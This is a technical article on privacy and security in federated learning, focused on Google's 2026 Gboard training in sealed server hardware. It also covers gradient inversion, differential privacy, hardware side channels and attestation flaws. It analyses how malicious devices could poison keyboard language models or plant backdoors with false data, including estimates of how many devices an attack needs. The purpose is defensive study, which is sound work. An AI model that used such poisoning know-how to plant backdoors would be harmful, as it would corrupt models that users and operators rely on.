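Gradients can expose an agent's experience, just as they can expose ordinary training data. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) reconstructed observations, actions and rewards from the gradients of value networks, which estimate future reward. Many different experiences can produce the same gradient, so the attack uses a model of how the environment behaves and a sample of 0.3% of the training data to favour experiences that are physically plausible.

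Adding noise to the gradients stopped the attack, but it also ruined the policy. The table shows results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

| Variance of the noise | Actions recovered | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 81% | 95.5 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 73.5 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 35 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 20.3 |

Larger batches offer more protection. In Pong, reconstruction often failed when a gradient combined more than three steps of experience, but in Hopper it still worked fairly well with ten. A device in Fang and colleagues' CartPole tests averages 16 runs of up to 500 steps each, far more than He and Anle tried to reconstruct. Their attack is therefore a more realistic threat to systems that upload value gradients from a few steps at a time than to FedPG-BR.

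The finished policy can also leak information. *Locally Private Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions a cleaning robot whose policy could reveal the layout of the room where it trained. The paper's system adds noise to each gradient before upload. *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuo, Feng and colleagues, 2019) had already added noise to the information that agents share.

### Combining secure aggregation with a filter

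Secure aggregation would hide each gradient without adding noise to the total. No published system seems to combine it with a filter designed for policy gradients, although both exist separately.

FedPG-BR's filter cannot read masked uploads, but it should work in the two-server system that runs Krum and other distance rules on split updates. The filter also needs each upload's distance from the average of a group, but the servers can calculate this from the pairwise distances:

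‖x − average‖² = mean of ‖x − xⱼ‖² − ½ · mean of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

where xᵢ and xⱼ range over all the uploads in the group. FedPG-BR averages more than half of the uploads, so it would not expose a single device's gradient as Krum does. One server would still learn all the distances, and the two must not collude.

Fang and colleagues' voting method is another option. Its proof holds for any aggregation rule within the groups, so each group could use ordinary secure aggregation and a plain average. A single bad device could then ruin its group's policy, so five groups would withstand at most two bad devices. Splitting 30 devices into 15 pairs would raise this limit to seven, but each policy would learn from only two devices, and either device could work out the other's gradient by subtracting its own from the total.

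## Google's 2026 move from device-computed updates to sealed server hardware

In Google's newest system for training its Gboard keyboard models, phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates. Google's servers train on the data inside sealed hardware that should keep out even Google. Because phones send no updates, Google no longer has to choose between hiding them and inspecting them. Google announced the system on 2 October in Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), and a paper of the same title by Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explains how it works.

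### From the phone to the finished model

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that the operating system and the machine's operator cannot read. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and decrypts it only for the program inside. Google uses two versions, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

A phone also has to check which program the sealed hardware is running. In a process called attestation, the processor computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's certificates. Google publishes source code that always compiles to a program with the same hash, so outsiders can check that the running software matches the published code.

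Training then works as follows:

1. The author of a training job writes an access policy, which contains the whole Python training program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it. The policy goes into a public log.
2. A key service, which itself runs in sealed hardware, creates an encryption key.
3. The phone checks that the log contains both the policy and the key service's software. It encrypts its training data, ties the policy to it and uploads both.
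4. A sealed server asks the key service for the decryption key. The key service checks the server's attestation and hands over the key only if the policy allows it.
5. The server runs the program and shares the work with other sealed machines, after checking their attestation too.
6. The program adds noise to the model and releases it.

The phone has to check only the key service and can go offline long before training starts. The log lets anyone see the policies and stops Google from quietly giving some phones a different policy from the rest. Google had already used the same key service for statistics. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how it helped count the topics of recordings made with a Pixel phone app.

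The key service erases each key after a set time, which makes the uploads unreadable. If keys last 30 days and collection takes six, 24 days remain for training. But the key service has to rely on the operator's clock, so Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, call the time limit "best-effort" and say that outsiders cannot verify it.

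The key service also controls restarts. Suppose a program saves its progress after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes in round 206, it may resume from the progress saved after rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier. Otherwise, Google could make it release the model from round 200 repeatedly with fresh noise, then average the copies to remove the noise.

### Differential privacy

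Sealed hardware does not stop a finished model from repeating something private that it learned from one person. Differential privacy limits how much one device's data can affect the result. If M is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one device's data, and S is any set of possible models, then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small, someone who examines the model can learn little about whether a particular device took part. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

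The usual way to achieve this in training is to clip each device's update gᵢ to a maximum length C, as in norm clipping, and add random noise to the sum:

Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise with standard deviation z·C

For example, suppose the updates are single numbers, C is 1 and z is 5. The true sum is 100 with one person's data and 99 without it. A published result of 110 is about 1.5 times as likely with that data as without it. A result of 150 would be about 7.5 times as likely, but it would almost never occur, and δ covers such cases. Clipping is necessary because no fixed amount of noise could hide an update of unlimited size.

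Every further round that uses the same person's data reveals a little more, and the total is called the privacy budget. Google reports it as ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. The single sum in the example uses ρ = 1/(2z²), or 0.02. A standard formula converts ρ into ε:

ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

Google's training method also makes the noise in each round partly cancel the noise from earlier rounds, so the model ends up with less noise. For a given privacy budget, this works best when each device takes part in only a few rounds, spaced far apart.

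### What improved

Daly and colleagues compared the old and new systems on a Japanese and an English keyboard model. Each round used 6,500 devices.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Japanese model** | | |
| Devices whose data the training used | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| **English model after 5,000 rounds** | | |
| Most rounds any device joined | 8 | 3 |
| Shortest gap between a device's rounds | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |
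| Noise multiplier z needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| **English models in the live test** | | |
| Privacy budget ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The old system took 38 days to train the Japanese model, and 35.5 million phones were available at some point during that time. Of these, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected its 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data.

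Having all the data in advance also lets the program schedule when each upload is used. The English model had 11.8 million uploads and trained for 5,000 rounds of 6,500 uploads each. That makes 32.5 million places to fill, so no upload needs to appear more than three times. The old system had to take whichever phones were available, so some phones could have taken part eight times. The smaller privacy budget therefore comes from better scheduling, which is possible because the hardware makes it acceptable to collect the data first.

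In the live test, each group had 3.5 million devices. Typing speed and the share of words people changed were about the same with the new model as with the existing one. The paper's abstract mentions better accuracy, but the experiments include no accuracy figures.

The new model's budget of 0.215 is about a third of the old model's 0.641, after adjusting for the same noise method. With the δ of 10⁻¹⁰ that Google used for earlier models, the formula gives an ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. One device's data can therefore make a given outcome up to about 106 times as likely, compared with about 4,100 times before. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) calls an ε of 10 reasonable and an ε of 1 strong. At least one earlier Gboard model had a budget of 0.0144, according to Daly and colleagues in *Federated Learning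 in Practice*, but users had to trust Google's server to add that noise. Outsiders can now check the program that adds it.

The new system has not yet trained a model too large for phones. Its largest has 10 million weights, and the 2024 paper put the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors in the sealed machines.

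### Is it still federated learning?

The new system does not meet the definition in the 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, which requires raw data to be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a definition that requires devices to keep full control over their data, over which programs may use it, and over how those programs anonymize the results, regardless of where the data is. The same paper proposed moving training into sealed servers, so Google changed the definition with a design like this in mind.

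A good argument for the change is that an uploaded gradient can reveal the data it was computed from, and under the old system nobody outside Google could check what the server did with the gradient. Restricting where data is stored can therefore protect it less than restricting who can use it.

But the older definition was also easy for phone users to understand. In 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* still described the method as keeping raw data, such as what people type, on each user's device. Anyone who remembers that description would be surprised that the keyboard now uploads training data, even in encrypted form. Users can still opt out. A failure would also be more serious than before, because an attacker who broke into the sealed hardware would get the training data itself instead of having to reconstruct it from a gradient. "Confidential server training with rules that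 the devices enforce" would be a clearer name for the new system.

### What it means for poisoning

Daly and colleagues did not test poisoning, and their paper mentions it only when describing another system. The effects on poisoning are therefore inferences from the design.

The main change is that a malicious phone can no longer send an arbitrary update. It can still send false data, but the sealed program computes the update from that data. This rules out model replacement, an attack that needs a greatly enlarged update. Clipping also limits each upload to 1/6,500 of the round's total weight, and in the English model each upload took part in at most three rounds.

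False data can still plant a backdoor, especially one for rare inputs that honest data never contradicts. To have one bad upload in each of the 5,000 rounds, an attacker would need at least 1,667 devices, or only about 0.014% of the 11.8 million. But each bad upload would have far less weight than the attackers had in the RoFL experiments, where they made up at least one in 40 of the devices in a round. Nobody has published a test of whether such a weak but constant attack would work.

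Differential privacy also gives some protection against backdoors. If a backdoor would otherwise appear in one trained model in a million, a single device could raise the chance to at most about one in ten thousand. The protection weakens quickly when devices work together, because the privacy budget ρ grows with the square of their number. For ten devices, ρ is 21.5 and ε is about 66, which is too weak a guarantee to limit an attack in practice.

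The sealed program could also filter poisoned data, because it can read every upload. It could run Krum or FLTrust without any of the slow cryptography that encrypted filtering needs, or check the text itself for signs of tampering. Two difficulties remain:

- Rules that compare devices with one another complicate the privacy proof. With clipping, removing one person's data changes only that person's contribution. With Krum, it could change which other device the rule selects, so the program might need much more noise. A check that looks at one upload at a time avoids this.
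- The program is public, so attackers can study the filter. Google could keep some settings secret by loading them while the program runs, as the system allows.

Google's staff also cannot open a suspicious upload to see what went wrong. They can learn only what the published program releases.

### Whether the hardware deserves the trust

The system's privacy depends on the hardware's seal, which has known weaknesses. One is the side channel, a leak through something the operator can observe from outside, such as timing, message lengths or patterns of memory access. For instance, a language model stores separate weights for each word, so an operator who could see which memory the program used might work out which words someone had typed.

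*SNPeek* (2025) presents a tool for finding such side-channel leaks on AMD's hardware and applies it to three privacy applications. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem on Intel's hardware and notes that most deployments exclude side channels from the threats they defend against. Google's design also excludes them, although some Google researchers contributed to *TDXRay*.

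Attestation can fail too. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that an attacker could forge attestation reports on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. Other researchers read encrypted data by attaching equipment to a server's memory. AMD confirmed that attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) but said it planned no fix, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. This matters more here than in ordinary cloud computing, since the company the hardware is meant to keep out may also control the building that houses the servers.

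In *Confidential Federated Computations*, the original design for the system, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) explicitly exclude physical attacks and side channels. They argue that users are safe as long as either the hardware works or the rest of the platform is honest, so a chip flaw exposes users only if someone with access exploits it. This is a reasonable defense against a single dishonest employee or an outside intruder, but once an exploitable flaw exists, it offers little protection against an operator that is dishonest or that a government compels to cooperate. Users must also trust that the chip maker does not collude with Google.

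The public log has a different weakness, which is that a phone can check that a policy is in the log but not whether the program in it protects privacy. Someone has to read the Python code to determine that, and the paper names no outside group that has done so. A dishonest log operator might also show different histories to different people. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that detecting this requires either outside readers who compare what they see or independent witnesses.

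Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding side channels in sealed hardware, so their system for Google's SafetyCore statistics adds a layer of cryptography. It sums encrypted values inside the hardware, so even someone who broke into the hardware would not find any single phone's data in readable form. This works because the server only has to compute sums. The keyboard system has to read the training data to compute gradients, and Daly and colleagues describe no second layer of protection for it. Phones could go back to computing the gradients and encrypt them for addition, but Google would then lose most of what it gained from the move.

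### Sealed hardware in other systems

Meta's Papaya uses sealed hardware only to help the server combine updates, which phones still compute. The hardware is Intel SGX enclaves, an older kind of sealed environment. According to Eichner and colleagues, each phone hides its update with random numbers and sends the enclave an encrypted seed for them. Phones can upload whenever they are ready, as in Google's new system, but the raw data stays on the phone. Eichner and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify what Papaya's servers do.

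Intel's OpenFL library can put enclaves on the training machines as well as the server. Before accepting an update, the server's enclave checks which code ran in each training machine's enclave, partly to prevent poisoning. The owner of a machine then cannot skip the training and send an invented update. This gives much the same protection as Google's design without moving the raw data, but every participant needs suitable hardware, which is more realistic for hospitals than for phones.

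| System | Where the update is computed | What leaves the device | What a malicious device can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's old system | Phone | Update | Any update |
| Google's new system | Sealed server | Encrypted training data | False data |
| Papaya | Phone | Hidden update | Any update |
| OpenFL with enclaves at both ends | Sealed part of the training machine | Update | An update trained on false data |

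The last column again follows from the designs and assumes that the seals hold.

Takagi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, give the devices themselves a part in checking the server. They address the danger that an operator restarts a sealed program from an old copy, or runs two copies at once. By repeating a round with different participants, the operator could work out the noise and recover earlier updates. Google prevents this with its key service, which keeps the same records on several sealed machines. Takagi and Hasegawa use randomly chosen devices instead:

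1. The enclave produces signed evidence of its software, its inputs and the history of earlier rounds.
2. The auditors chosen in the previous round check the evidence. Each one signs only if it has not already signed for the same point in the history.
3. If enough of them sign, always more than half, the enclave picks the next auditors at random and combines the updates.

Two copies of the program cannot both get enough signatures unless many auditors are corrupt. Takagi and Hasegawa calculated the number of auditors needed for 10 million devices and 10,000 rounds. If 10% of devices are corrupt and 10% drop out, 129 auditors per round keep the chance of a successful attack at any point in training below one in 100 million. Each audit uses about 5 kilobytes of data, and roughly seven in eight devices would never do one. The required number of auditors rises quickly when fewer devices are online,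 because corrupt devices could then make up a larger share of those available.

The auditors rely on the same attestation as everyone else, so they would not notice a forged report or a side channel. They check that the server runs the expected program, but someone still has to decide whether that program is good.
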